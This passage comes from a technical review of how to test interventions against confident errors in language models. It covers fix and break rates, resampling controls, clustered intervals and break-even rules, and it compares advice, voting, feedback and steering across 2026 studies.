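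Goel and colleagues trained the probes to detect the altered step, so the internal states may still contain information about the final answer. A probe trained on final answers might do better. The experiment does show that a high score on one task doesn't guarantee success on a closely related one, even on the same problems.

### Access, cost and blind spots

The next table compares the four approaches. The costs are for checking one answer.

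| Approach | Access needed | Cost | Errors it can miss | Likely false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare other models' answers | Text only | About ten answers, two from each of five models | Errors the models share | Open questions, and facts that only one model knows |
| Reword the question | Text only | Six to twelve answers, plus the paraphrasing | Errors that survive every wording | Paraphrases that change the meaning |
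| EPGS | Gradients | One answer and two gradient calculations | Well-supported falsehoods, and errors that don't involve a named entity | Rare facts |
| Probe | Internal states and graded training answers | Very little after training, plus one pass through any verifier | Errors unlike those in the training set | Right answers on unfamiliar topics |

EPGS avoids repeated sampling but isn't necessarily faster. In the team's timings on trivia with Llama 3 8B, it took 274 seconds and used 18 gigabytes of memory, while semantic entropy took 113 seconds and used 14.6 gigabytes.

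Users of closed models such as GPT-6 Astra can't obtain gradients or internal states, so they are left with rewording the question and comparing answers across models. They can easily do both at once by giving each model a different wording. However, if the answers then disagree, they can't tell whether the wording or the model is the cause unless they also try the same wording on several models. Both checks could miss an error that all the models learned from the same widely copied source, and finding it would require evidence from outside the models.

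## How to test an intervention aimed at confident errors

An intervention is any change meant to improve a model's answers, such as supplying a definition, asking the model to check its work or passing the question to another model. The usual test, comparing accuracy with and without the intervention, can mislead when the target is confident errors. The intervention may raise accuracy on questions where the model was already unsure while the confident errors remain. It may also correct some confident errors but change right answers, which have the same low spread, to wrong ones.

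### A test in five steps

1. **Sample a baseline.** Ask the unchanged model every question several times, with fixed settings and a new conversation each time.

2. **Sort the questions.** Use agreement and the answer key to put each question in one of four groups, according to whether its samples agree or scatter and whether the most common answer is right or wrong.

3. **Apply the intervention to every group**, including the questions the model already gets right.

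4. **Draw fresh samples.** Ask every question again with the intervention, and again without it. The samples from the first step only sort the questions and don't count towards the result.

5. **Report each group separately**, giving a fix rate for the wrong groups and a break rate for the right ones.

Testing an intervention requires both the fix rate, which is the share of wrong answers that become right, and the break rate, which is the share of right answers that become wrong. In *HalluPrism*, Prakash, Dasgupta and Chakraborty (2026) tried to correct Qwen3-VL's answers to 340 questions about the relative positions of objects in images. A general reasoning prompt lowered accuracy from 87.4 to 76.2 percent. Choosing one of three prompts, based on how each answer had responded to changes in the image and question, left accuracy at 87.6 percent. The published percentages imply that the general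 prompt fixed 8 of 43 wrong answers and broke 46 of 297 right ones, while the chosen prompts fixed 9 and broke 8. The fix rates were almost equal, so nearly all of the difference in accuracy came from broken answers.

The next table uses invented results for 1,000 questions to show how an intervention can raise accuracy while failing on confident errors. The last column gives the difference between the two rates as a number of answers.

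| Group | Questions | Changed by resampling alone | Changed with the intervention | Effect on right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples agree, right | 600 | 1% broken | 4% broken | −18 |
| Samples agree, wrong | 120 | 5% fixed | 10% fixed | +6 |
| Samples scatter, right | 100 | 45% broken | 30% broken | +15 |
| Samples scatter, wrong | 180 | 25% fixed | 45% fixed | +36 |

Overall accuracy rises by 3.9 points, but all of the gain comes from questions where the samples disagree. On questions where they agree, the intervention corrects 6 more wrong answers than resampling would, but it also changes 18 more correct answers to wrong ones.

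Alkiek, Jurgens and Vydiswaran (2026) used much of this design in *Instruction Retrieval at Inference Time for Small Language Models*. They gave small Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4 models advice that GPT-5 had written for similar exam questions, and tested which kinds of wrong answer it corrected. They first drew five samples per question at temperature 0.7 and sorted the questions into four groups: always right, usually right (three or four of five), rarely right (one or two) and always wrong. They then drew three fresh samples under each intervention and counted a question as fixed only if all three were right. They also drew three fresh samples with no intervention, and subtracted the share of questions fixed in those from the share fixed under each intervention.

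They grouped questions only by how many samples were right. A question with five different wrong answers and a question with the same wrong answer five times both count as always wrong, although only the second is a confident error. They also reran only the questions with at least one wrong sample, so the analysis has no break rate for questions the model always got right.

On a separate set of medical questions, the share of right answers that the advice made wrong varied widely. It was 7 percent when both the advice and a set of textbook passages contained the deciding fact, and 36 percent when neither did. Some of that gap may come from difficulty, since a model is more likely to have guessed its right answers to questions that neither text covers.

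### Errors that disappear on resampling

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 20 percent of the time. There is a 33 percent chance (0.8⁵) that all five samples used to sort the question will be wrong, in which case the question will count as always wrong. On the next attempt, the model still has a 20 percent chance of being right. The model may therefore seem to improve on the question even though neither the model nor the prompt has changed, an effect called regression to the mean.

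The size of the effect depends on the mix of questions and on what counts as a fix. Suppose a test contains 100 questions that the model never gets right and 100 that it gets right 20 percent of the time. With five samples per question, the model will get about 133 questions wrong every time, including 33 that it can sometimes answer. The next table shows how many would appear fixed with no intervention.

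| Rule for counting a question as fixed | Questions fixed by chance | Apparent fix rate |
|---|---|---|
| One fresh sample is right | 7 | 5% |
| At least one of three fresh samples is right | 16 | 12% |
| All three fresh samples are right | 0.3 | 0.2% |

Alkiek and colleagues' strict rule, which requires all three samples to be right, nearly removes the problem for this group, but it can miss real progress. If an intervention raised a question's chance of a right answer from 0 to 50 percent, the question would pass only one time in eight.

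Right answers have the same problem in reverse. If the model gets a question right 80 percent of the time, five samples will all be right 33 percent of the time, making the model seem always right on that question. A new sample will still be wrong 20 percent of the time. Without a control, a researcher would mistakenly attribute those errors to the intervention.

Using more sorting samples reduces misclassification. With ten, a question that the model gets right 20 percent of the time has only an 11 percent chance of being wrong in every sample. Some such questions will still be misclassified, so the test also needs separate scoring samples and a control that only resamples. If researchers scored the baseline with the sorting samples, the always-wrong group would start with an accuracy of exactly zero, and any change would count as improvement. When researchers score both conditions with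 fresh samples, the chance improvements appear in both and cancel out in the difference.

The control condition alone can produce much of an intervention's measured effect. In Huang and colleagues' test of Mistral 7B, simply asking again removed nearly half as many high-confidence errors as telling the model to admit doubt.

Researchers can test the analysis by running it on two sets of samples from the unchanged model, treating one set as if it came from the model after the intervention. If the analysis finds an effect, something is wrong with the sorting, the grading or the intervals. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test of this kind.

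### Other controls

Resampling shows what would have happened without help, but testing whether the content of the help matters requires another control, because almost any added text may change some answers. Alkiek and colleagues gave the models random advice from the same collection as the advice chosen for each question. On medical questions, the random advice lowered average accuracy by 2.0 points, while the chosen advice raised it by 10.6, so the gain came from the content of the advice.

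Advice can also reveal the answer. To check for this, the team hid the question and showed the models only the options and the advice. The models picked the right option 38 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent when they saw the options alone. With textbook passages in place of the advice, they scored 40 percent, so the advice revealed about as much as ordinary reference text on the topic.

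Telling a model that its answer was wrong is a more serious leak, because it requires the answer key. With two options, this gives away the right answer, and with four, a model that picks at random from the other three will be right a third of the time. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026), a study of self-correction in small models, used this message alone as a baseline. Accuracy rose by an average of only 2.45 percent, and the study attributes part of that gain to chance changes and to having fewer options left.

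A fair test also includes the simplest alternative. Ding simulated a system that passed a question to a larger GPT-4.1 model when the smaller one's samples disagreed. Its best accuracy was 36 percent, which was better than passing on questions at random (34 percent) but worse than always using the mid-sized GPT-4.1 mini (40 percent).

### Intervals that count questions, not samples

Three samples of one question are not three independent pieces of evidence. If the model repeats its answer, the second and third add almost nothing, and confident errors are the questions on which a model does this most. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a standard error that allows for such clusters:

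SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄))

SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of scored samples, s_i and s_j are the scores of two samples, and s̄ is the average score. The sum covers every ordered pair of different samples from the same question.

Suppose an intervention fixes 50 of 100 confident errors in all three fresh samples and leaves the other 50 wrong in all three. The ordinary formula treats these as 300 independent results and gives a standard error of 2.9 points. The corrected formula adds 0.25 to the sum for each of the six ordered pairs of samples per question, which raises the standard error to 5.0 points. One sample per question would give the same standard error, because the extra samples added no information.

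A bootstrap does the same thing without a formula. It draws questions at random, with replacement, from the test set, recalculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times to see how much the result varies. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, keeps all of a question's samples together in each draw. For an intervention, each draw should also keep a question's control samples with its intervention samples, so that results are compared on the same question and differences in difficulty largely cancel out. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites Messing (2026), who found that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60 percent too small.

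A test with 1,000 questions may contain only a few dozen confident errors. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that the usual confidence intervals, which assume a bell-shaped distribution, are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred data points. For instance, if an intervention breaks none of 20 right answers, the usual formula gives a break rate of zero with no uncertainty, but an intervention with a true break rate of 14 percent would produce that result one time in twenty. Exact binomial intervals avoid this mistake when there is one answer per question, and a Bayesian model can handle several answers per question.

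### When the answer key is missing

Researchers with an answer key can apply an intervention to confident errors alone. A user without one can only apply it to all answers on which the samples agree, including correct ones. An intervention that performs very well on known errors may therefore lower accuracy in use by changing correct answers to wrong ones.

Let n be the number of selected answers, w the share of them that are wrong, f the fix rate and b the break rate. The intervention fixes nwf answers and breaks n(1 − w)b, so

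net change = n[wf − (1 − w)b]

This is positive only if wf exceeds (1 − w)b, or equivalently if

w > b / (f + b)

If the test uses an answer key to select only errors, then w, the share of selected answers that are wrong, is 1, and the break rate doesn't affect the result. Without a key, an intervention that fixes 20 percent of wrong answers and breaks 5 percent of right ones would raise accuracy only if more than 20 percent of the selected answers were wrong.

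At the rates in Ding's audit, a system that selected GPT-4.1's GPQA answers with at least 80 percent agreement would pick 770 out of 1,000, and 48 percent of those would be wrong. The next table applies the illustrative rates of 20 and 5 percent to 770 answers with different shares of errors. The 14 percent share is roughly what Gemini 3.5 Flash had on legal documents, and the 6 percent share is roughly what GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had on finance.

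| Selected answers that are wrong | Fixed | Broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 74 | 20 | +54 |
| 20% | 31 | 31 | 0 |
| 14% | 22 | 33 | −12 |
| 6% | 9 | 36 | −27 |
| 5% | 8 | 37 | −29 |

The same intervention gains 54 answers on a very hard test and loses 29 on an easy one. Ding's 95 percent interval for the share of errors is 40 to 56 percent, so the gain would be between 39 and 69. If 5 percent of answers were wrong, the intervention would help only with a break rate below about 1 percent.

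The rule gives equal weight to breaking a right answer and fixing a wrong one. If breaking a right answer matters k times as much, the condition becomes wf > k(1 − w)b. A clinic might set k above 1 if its staff have already acted on the first answer.

Selecting for agreement usually makes this condition harder to meet, because answers that agree are wrong less often than the rest. Selecting for low confidence usually makes it easier to meet, but may still not be enough. Chatterjee, Purver and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Errors Is Not Enough*, studied classifiers that judge whether a news article is positive, negative or neutral about a person or organisation. On a set of Slovenian articles, the main classifier was wrong on 20 percent of all its answers and on 42 percent (90 of 216) of the least confident tenth. The team then tried several corrections on those 216 answers.

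| Correction | Fixed | Broken | Fix rate | Break rate | Share wrong needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use a second classifier instead | 24 | 59 | 27% | 47% | 64% |
| Average the two classifiers | 20 | 42 | 22% | 33% | 60% |
| Ask the language model Gemma 3 27B, with the name hidden | 8 | 17 | 9% | 13% | 60% |
| Ask Gemma 3 27B, with the name shown | 11 | 9 | 12% | 7% | 37% |

The second classifier fixed the most errors but also did the most harm. Only the last correction had a break-even point below 42 percent, and its net gain was two answers.

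With the name hidden, 17 of Gemma's answers changed from right to wrong and only eight from wrong to right, yet the team's main score rose slightly. That score gives the three classes equal weight, and all eight fixes were in the two rare classes, while 16 of the 17 broken answers were in the most common class, neutral. Counting fixed and broken answers can therefore show a loss that a summary score misses.

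Someone who tries many corrections and reports the best will also overstate the gain. Chatterjee and colleagues used development data to compare 80 combinations of confidence score, number of answers selected and correction. They chose one combination for each of two datasets and ran it on the test data. The gains were 1.02 and 1.71 points, and the interval for the smaller gain included zero.

The break-even rule also explains why self-correction can do the most harm where a model is already good. *MatSciBench* (2025) asked five models without extended reasoning to review their own answers to materials science questions. The reviews improved 233 answers and worsened 342. Accuracy fell by 2.6 percent on easy questions and 1.1 percent on hard ones, where fewer answers had been right to begin with. When a right answer became wrong, the main cause in 70 percent of cases was that the model had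 wrongly identified a fault in it.

Making an intervention stronger often raises both rates. In a small validation test of steering on Llama 3.1 8B, *HACK* compared several ways of altering the model's internal state. A gentle change to the attention heads fixed 13 percent of the errors on questions the model could answer and kept 98 percent of the right answers. Doubling the strength fixed 29 percent but kept only 90 percent. The researchers chose the gentler version. But with a fix rate of 13 percent and a break rate of 2 percent, steering raises accuracy only if more than about 15 percent of the answers are wrong without it. Llama got about 12 percent of these questions wrong under the prompts in that test, so steering every answer would probably have lowered accuracy a little.

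### Accurate warnings that made agents worse

A better detector raises w, the share of selected answers that are wrong, but it doesn't determine what happens after the warning. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, tested this on agents, models that work through a task in steps, such as searching for a page and reading it before answering. They trained a small model, the critic, to predict from a partly finished run whether the agent would fail. On tasks outside its training data, the critic's AUROC was 0.94.

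When the critic estimated a chance of failure above 60 percent, the system either undid the agent's last step and let it try again, or added a warning and let it continue. The team ran each agent with and without the critic on the same tasks. They call the fix rate "recovery" and the break rate "disruption". The success rates in the table are from HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several pages. The recovery and disruption rates also include GAIA, a smaller and harder set of tasks for general assistants.

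| Agent | Success without the critic | Best result with the critic | Recovery rate | Disruption rate | Failure rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 25% | 15% | 37% |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 17% | 22% | 56% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 12% | 35% | 75% |

All three agents' failure rates on HotPotQA were below their break-even points, and none improved with the critic. MiniMax lost more than 25 points.

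The recovery and disruption rates are less reliable than the success rates. Qwen3 8B failed on 81 percent of the GAIA tasks, well above its break-even point, but every version of the intervention lowered its success there. The published counts behind its rates, 66 recoveries and 31 disruptions, would be a net gain, but the agent did worse with the critic on both sets, so the counts evidently don't match the runs in the main results. The rates also lack a resampling control, and an agent that succeeds half the time on a task will often "recover" or be "disrupted" between two runs without the intervention.

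In every example where intervention turned a success into a failure, the agent would have answered correctly within its first steps. Asked when a certain variety show was created, Qwen3 8B without the critic immediately gave the right year, 1974. After three interventions, it searched at length and answered 2004. With the critic, MiniMax often got stuck in repeated attempts and ran out of steps, and the share of HotPotQA tasks it left unanswered rose from 3 to 46 percent.

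Using a critic to time the interventions made little difference. On HotPotQA, Qwen3 8B succeeded on 51 percent of the tasks when the critic chose when to intervene and on 49 percent when the system intervened equally often at random. Changing the critic's threshold never restored the agent's original success rate of 57 percent, and a critic with 14 billion parameters predicted failure no better than the small one.

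The team also calculated that a perfect critic, intervening only in runs that would otherwise fail, would gain 4 to 8 points, while choosing the better of two complete runs would gain 7 to 11. Both calculations rely on knowing which runs failed, so both gains include tasks that would have succeeded on a second try anyway.

On ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, the agents nearly always failed, and the critic helped slightly. In a pilot with 50 tasks, Qwen3 8B failed 89 percent of the time. The critic's recovery rate was about 12 percent and its disruption rate about 56 percent, which put the break-even failure rate at 82 percent. Because the agent failed more often than that, the pilot predicted a gain, and on the full set of 202 tasks the success rate rose from 5.8 to 8.6 percent. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before turning on such a system. That is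 enough to expose a collapse like MiniMax's, but it gives only a rough estimate of a rare outcome, since at a success rate of 11 percent, 50 tasks contain only five or six successes to disrupt.

### A score for the most certain errors

*HACK* has a measure that keeps good average results from hiding failures on certain errors. It applies to the class called certainty misalignment (CM), the high-certainty errors on questions that the model can answer. If C is the set of these errors and M is the set of all errors that a method successfully handles, then

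CM-Score = |M ∩ C| / |C|

The CM-Score is the share of confident errors that a method handles. Suppose a model makes 200 errors, 40 of them confident, and a method handles 120 of the 200 but only 8 of the 40. The method handles 60 percent of all errors, but its CM-Score is 0.2.

The strict version of the score includes only errors certain by all three of the study's certainty measures, and a flexible version includes those certain by at least one.

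The study compared four kinds of method, averaging the results over six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters:

- **Prompting**, such as asking the model to reflect on its answer, did well on some general measures but had the lowest CM-Score.
- **Declining when certainty is low**, judged by the variety or the average probability of sampled answers, had high accuracy overall and on errors in general, but a much lower CM-Score.
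- **A probe** on the model's internal states did almost as well on certain errors as on others.
- **A probe trained mostly on certain errors**, which made up 65 percent of its training examples, had the highest CM-Score. It beat the general-purpose methods by 1 to 5 percent.

Methods based on certainty did poorly partly because the study chose these errors for their high certainty. Semantic entropy had the same disadvantage in Tan and colleagues' comparison. The result for prompting is more informative.

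Declining to answer counts as handling an error under the CM-Score, so the score is closer to a detection rate than to a fix rate. It also ignores right answers, so a system that declined every question would get a perfect 1. *HACK* reports accuracy on right answers separately to guard against this. The best comparison would be with right answers of equally high certainty, because a method for catching confident errors is most likely to withhold those by mistake.

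### What a report of such a test should state

- The model version and date, the prompt, the temperature and any token cut-off, for both the sorting and the scoring samples.
- The number of samples for each purpose, the agreement threshold, and the number of questions in each group.
- Whether the answer key helped choose which answers received the intervention. If it did, the report should also give the result of selecting by agreement alone.
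- The numbers of answers fixed and broken in each group, next to the numbers from resampling alone.
- What counts as a fix, with refusals listed separately from corrected answers.
- Intervals that treat each question as one unit, and the method behind them.
- Which data the researchers used to choose the intervention and its settings, and which they kept for the final test.
- How many of the apparent confident errors someone checked by hand for a faulty answer key.

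## Which interventions fix which errors

Interventions differ in what they add or change. Voting over several samples adds attempts, and extended thinking adds reasoning, but neither supplies a fact that the model lacks. A definition or a textbook passage can supply one. Telling a model that it may be wrong pressures it to reconsider without giving it new information, and steering alters the model's internal activity while it answers.

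Another attempt may fix an error if the model gives the right answer in some samples, but the model may need outside help if every sample is wrong. Most results fit this expectation, though few researchers have sorted errors by how much the samples agree before testing a fix.

### More attempts or missing facts

Alkiek and colleagues compared both kinds of help on the same medical, law and mathematics questions. GPT-5 wrote the advice in three parts: background facts, a procedure for answering, and a list of common mistakes. It wrote one set of advice for every three similar training questions and based the list of mistakes on the small models' wrong answers to those questions. For each new question, a model received the five closest sets.

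One medical question describes a woman with ulcerative colitis who has a fever, low blood pressure and a rigid, distended abdomen. The right next step is a plain X-ray, but every small model chose a colonoscopy or a CT scan on every attempt. According to the background facts, an X-ray can confirm the suspected condition and a colonoscopy could perforate the bowel. With the advice, Qwen 3.5 2B chose the X-ray.

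Questions like this one, with all five initial samples wrong, made up 8 to 25 percent of the medical questions, depending on the model, 21 to 32 percent of the law questions, and about 6 percent of the mathematics questions. The team tried six interventions on four Qwen and Gemma models. They counted a question as fixed only if three new samples were all correct, and they subtracted the share of questions that resampling alone fixed.

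After that subtraction, voting and extended thinking each fixed under 7 percent of the always-wrong questions in every subject. Background facts alone fixed 20 percent in medicine and about 10 percent in law. The next table gives the averages for the four models before the subtraction. The subtraction lowers the medical figure for background facts by only about one percentage point.

| Help given | Medicine | Law | Mathematics |
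|---|---|---|---|
| Vote over three samples | 6% | 4% | 4% |
| Extended thinking | 8% | 1% | 3% |
| Background facts | 21% | 10% | 7% |
| Procedure | 9% | 3% | 4% |
| Common mistakes | 16% | 6% | 4% |
| All three parts of the advice | 24% | 8% | 11% |

Most always-wrong questions stayed wrong whatever the team added.

The paper concludes that only background facts fix the always-wrong questions, but in medicine the list of common mistakes fixed 16 percent of those questions without the background facts. The two parts overlap. For the woman with colitis, for example, both include the advice to start with a plain X-ray. The experiment is therefore good evidence that relevant facts help, but weaker evidence that it matters which part of the advice contains them.

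Background facts also worked better on questions that the models sometimes got right than on questions they always got wrong. In medicine, the facts fixed 44 percent of the questions with one or two right samples out of five, about twice the rate for the always-wrong questions. Voting fixed 30 percent of the first group, so the facts were about one and a half times as effective as voting there. They were more than three times as effective as voting on the always-wrong questions.

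The test for voting also seems to have been easier. A vote over three samples succeeds if at least two are right, whereas the other kinds of help succeeded only if all three were right. If a model gets a question right 70 percent of the time, it has a 78 percent chance of passing the first test and a 34 percent chance of passing the second. Voting fixed 70 to 81 percent of the medical questions that the models usually got right, which suggests that two right samples were enough. Even with that advantage, it fixed few of the questions that the models always got wrong.

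The average for thinking combines very different results across models. Of the 101 medical questions that Qwen 3.5 4B got wrong in all five samples, thinking fixed 19 and background facts fixed 14. For Gemma 4 E4B, thinking fixed 1 of 188 and background facts fixed 54. More reasoning can therefore correct some of these errors, at least in some models.

The law results are based on only 35 to 55 questions per model that the model got wrong every time. Background facts fixed 18 of these 167 errors across the four models. In mathematics, both weak and strong models got about 6 percent of questions wrong every time, and GPT-5 itself scored only 90 percent on the test questions. Some of these errors may come from faulty answer keys, and advice could not fix those errors.

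The always-wrong group also includes uncertain errors. For the woman with colitis, for example, Qwen 3.5 2B sometimes chose a colonoscopy and sometimes a CT scan, both wrong. The 20 percent fix rate in medicine therefore covers an unknown mix of confident and uncertain errors.

### Does the deciding fact matter?

Alkiek and colleagues also compared the advice with passages from medical textbooks. GPT-5 judged whether each text contained the fact that determined the answer. The table shows how many of the models' wrong answers each text corrected.

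| Deciding fact appears in | Corrected with textbook passages | Corrected with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Both texts | 58% | 65% |
| Advice only | 23% | 60% |
| Passages only | 44% | 30% |
| Neither | 22% | 22% |

The text with the deciding fact always did better than the text without it. About a fifth of the errors disappeared even when neither text contained the fact, probably in part because some answers change whenever the prompt does. The judge, GPT-5, was not independent, since it had written the advice and could see the right answers. Each wrong answer came from a single greedy reply, so the table doesn't separate confident errors from uncertain ones.

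A passage that lacks the deciding fact can still push the model towards a wrong option. GPT-5 classified the passages as misleading on 22 percent of the questions and the advice as misleading on 9 percent. On questions where only the advice contained the deciding fact, the passages turned 30 percent of right answers wrong, while the advice turned 12 percent wrong.

If voting mainly fixes uncertain errors and providing facts can also fix persistent ones, using both should help more than using either alone. The next table shows the accuracy gains on the test questions, averaged over five models.

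| Help given | Medicine | Law | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote over three samples | +2.4 | +0.9 | +3.3 |
| Advice | +10.6 | +3.3 | +2.4 |
| Both | +12.2 | +4.7 | +5.0 |

Combining voting with the advice gains nearly as much as the sum of their separate gains, so the two methods seem to correct errors on largely different questions. Voting did better than the advice only in mathematics, where the models had the fewest questions they always got wrong. Wu and Xiao found a similar result for missing definitions. Giving the model the source definition corrected far more errors than having it write its own explanation.

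### A second, slower attempt

A much larger model shows a similar split between more and less certain answers. *Reinforcement Inference* (2026) describes a system that asks DeepSeek-V3.2 to reason more deliberately about questions on which its first answer had high entropy. On 12,032 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, accuracy rose from 60.7 to 84.0 percent, with 61 percent more calls to the model. Asking every question again raised accuracy to 84.4 percent.

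If each extra call repeated one question, the system asked about 7,350 questions again and gained roughly 2,800 right answers. Repeating the other 4,700 or so, whose answers had low entropy, added only about 39 right answers overall.

The low-entropy group may have contained few errors, the second attempt may have repeated them, or it may have fixed some and broken about as many right answers. Only separate rates for wrong answers fixed and right answers broken could distinguish these explanations. The study also used deterministic decoding, which gives no varied samples, so low entropy here presumably means high token probability rather than high agreement among samples.

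Results in chemistry show both the uses and the limits of extra attempts when the right answer is rare. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to predict the main product of a chemical reaction. The model first imitated reasoning written by a larger model, Kimi K3, then trained on its own correct answers, and finally learned to prefer its correct answers to its wrong ones.

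After the final stage, the model got 42 percent of 5,000 test reactions right with one sample and 54 percent with a vote over nine. For 68 percent of the reactions, at least one of the nine samples was right. But on reactions that form heterocycles, a type of ring-shaped molecule, the nine samples almost never included the right product, so voting left accuracy near zero. Better starting knowledge helped with these reactions. A different model with 27 billion parameters got 43 percent of them right after imitating the same reasoning.

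Asking the 8B model to think more, or to consider alternatives, did not improve its accuracy at any stage. After the first stage, asking it to consider alternatives did more than double the rate of self-checking phrases such as "wait" and "let me reconsider".

### Telling a model that it is wrong

Aneesh and colleagues also tested pressure that contains no information. After the model's first answer, they sent one of several messages, regardless of whether the answer was right. They measured how many right answers became wrong and how many wrong ones became right. They used a fresh sample with no earlier conversation as a reference. The table gives the range over the three stages of training.

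| Second message | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers rescued |
|---|---|---|
| None (a fresh sample) | 25–42% | 17–18% |
| Review your answer | 3–6% | 1–2% |
| There may be an issue with it | 8–12% | 3–4% |
| It is wrong | 22–32% | 6% |
| An evaluator marked it wrong | 20–30% | 5–6% |
| It is correct | 2–3% | 1–2% |

An ideal model would ignore all of these messages, since none contains information about the reaction. After the final stage, telling the model that it was wrong lowered accuracy by 9.2 points compared with the neutral request for a review. By the break-even rule, the message would have helped only if more than about 83 percent of the first answers had been wrong, but 58 percent were.

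Asking the question again in a new conversation corrected nearly three times as many wrong answers as objecting did. When the user objected, the model could see its earlier answer but not the reasoning behind it, which may have kept its next answer close to the first. Many of the errors corrected in a new conversation were evidently uncertain ones, because a fresh sample got them right without help. Starting a new conversation works better than objecting for errors of that kind.

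Low spread across samples doesn't seem to mean that a model will defend its answer under pressure. Between the second and third stages, the share of right answers that a fresh sample missed fell from 28 to 25 percent, so the model repeated its right answers a little more reliably. Over the same period, the share of right answers it abandoned when told it was wrong rose from 22 to 32 percent.

The comparison is indirect, because the model got different reactions right at each stage and the team did not sort the individual answers by spread. It also covers one small model on one task.

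### Feedback that contains the answer

Better feedback fixes more errors, but even very good feedback leaves some uncorrected. In *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a feedback model access to nearly complete correct answers. It commented on each failed attempt, and the original model tried again, up to ten times. The original models included Llama 3.3, two Llama 4 models and Claude 3.7. All improved, but they remained less accurate than they could have been if they had fully used the feedback.

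On a mathematics competition with 30 problems, Llama 4 Maverick solved eight more problems when a stronger model explained its mistakes than when it received only right-or-wrong feedback on each answer. Similarly, in the medical results, facts helped more than extra attempts.

Jiang and colleagues report that models fixed almost none of their errors when semantic entropy was low, but roughly 40 to 80 percent when it was higher. This looks like direct evidence that confident errors are harder to correct.

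But the timing of the measurement weakens this evidence, because the team calculated entropy from 50 samples drawn with the earlier answer and the feedback already in the prompt. A model that repeats its wrong answer in all 50 samples has already resisted the feedback, so the entropy score partly measures the resistance it is supposed to predict. Testing whether an error that never varied before the feedback is harder to correct would require sampling from the original question alone.

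The team also tried forcing the models to give new answers. They drew 25 samples at a higher temperature, discarded any answer that had already failed, and chose at random from the rest. This improved accuracy, but it requires an answer key to show which answers failed and at least one sample with a different answer. If a wrong answer has probability 0.9, 25 samples will include an alternative 93 percent of the time, but at probability 0.99 this falls to 22 percent, so the method is weakest on the most confident errors.

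### Making a model question its own reasoning

In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) compared confident and uncertain errors more directly than the feedback studies did. They interrupted three Qwen3 models (1.7 to 14 billion parameters) and Olmo 3 Think (7 billion) during mathematics problems and had the models ask questions about their own reasoning.

The method works in four steps:

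1. The model stops partway through its solution and writes several possible questions about a step.
2. A probe reads the model's internal state before and after each question and predicts how likely the final answer is to be right.
3. If the lowest prediction is 0.6 or less, the system chooses the question with the highest prediction and sends it to a "teacher", which must not reveal the final answer.
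4. The model rewrites the step using the teacher's reply.

In most tests, the teacher was another copy of the same model with the same information, so the method added another attempt and a reason to doubt the current step, but no outside facts. On one set of problems, only 3 to 6 percent of the teacher's replies corrected anything, while 22 to 25 percent confirmed what the model had already written.

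Luo and colleagues grouped the results by whether the most common baseline answer was right and how many of the five baseline samples agreed on it. The next table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the number of cases in brackets. The last column averages the groups with less than full agreement.

| When the system intervened | Right, all five agree | Wrong, all five agree | Wrong, samples differ |
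|---|---|---|---|
| At steps that both the probe and an outside scoring model flagged | −13.8 (135) | +19.3 (28) | +6.1 (249) |
| At fixed intervals, if the probe flagged the step | −6.4 (582) | +8.0 (45) | +7.6 (321) |
| At fixed intervals on nearly every problem | −2.8 (1,084) | +3.2 (63) | +7.7 (293) |

In these figures, confident errors were not always harder to fix than uncertain ones. They improved much more in the first row, by about the same amount in the second, and less in the third. But the groups of confident errors are small. In the first row, the most common answer changed in only 8 of the 28 cases.

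According to the paper, the method with fixed intervals and the probe changed confidently right answers more than confidently wrong ones. This is true of the number of answers but not of the published rates. Accuracy fell by 6.4 points on the 582 confidently right cases, a loss of about 37 right answers, and rose by 8.0 points on the 45 confidently wrong cases, a gain of fewer than four.

That imbalance cancelled much of the benefit. In the first row, the system lost the equivalent of about 19 confidently right answers and gained about 5 from confident errors. Gains on uncertain errors offset this net loss, and accuracy across all cases where the system intervened rose by 0.2 points. With fixed intervals and the probe, accuracy fell by 1.3 points.

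Luo and colleagues were much better at finding errors than at correcting them. When both the probe and the scoring model had to flag a step, 51 percent of the selected cases were wrong, compared with 21 percent when the system intervened on nearly every problem. The 1.7B model did worse when a stronger teacher, Qwen3 14B, answered its questions at fixed intervals than when it answered them itself.

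Resampling alone could also explain part of the pattern, because some answers on which all five baseline samples agreed would change in a later attempt. With stricter selection, a larger share of the selected problems probably have such unstable answers, so right answers would appear to be harmed more from the bottom row to the top even if the questions had no effect. Confident errors would seem to improve for the same reason. Luo and colleagues compared the new samples with the ones they had used for sorting, without a fresh control, so we can't tell how much of either change the method caused.

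### Changing the model

In *HACK*, steering corrected a larger share of errors on questions the model could answer under another prompt than on questions it never answered correctly. This fits the other evidence that interventions that add no new facts work best when the model can already produce the answer. However, *HACK* grouped the questions by whether the model could answer them, not by whether it repeated the same wrong answer across samples.

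Further training can correct a mistake that a model makes across a class of questions. The dataset that Aneesh and colleagues used omits the reducing agent from nearly all of its reduction reactions. GPT-6 Astra, which was not told about this omission, usually predicted that no reaction would happen. It returned one of the starting molecules in 440 of its 445 wrong answers and got 2.6 percent of the reductions right. The 8B model, which was trained on reactions recorded this way, got 44 percent right.

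Claude Opus 5 usually got past the problem without training on the dataset. It usually proposed a reaction despite the missing agent, and it got 41 percent right. The team took only one answer per reaction from each large model, so these results show that an error repeated across many questions, but not whether it would repeat across samples of the same question.

### How direct the comparisons are

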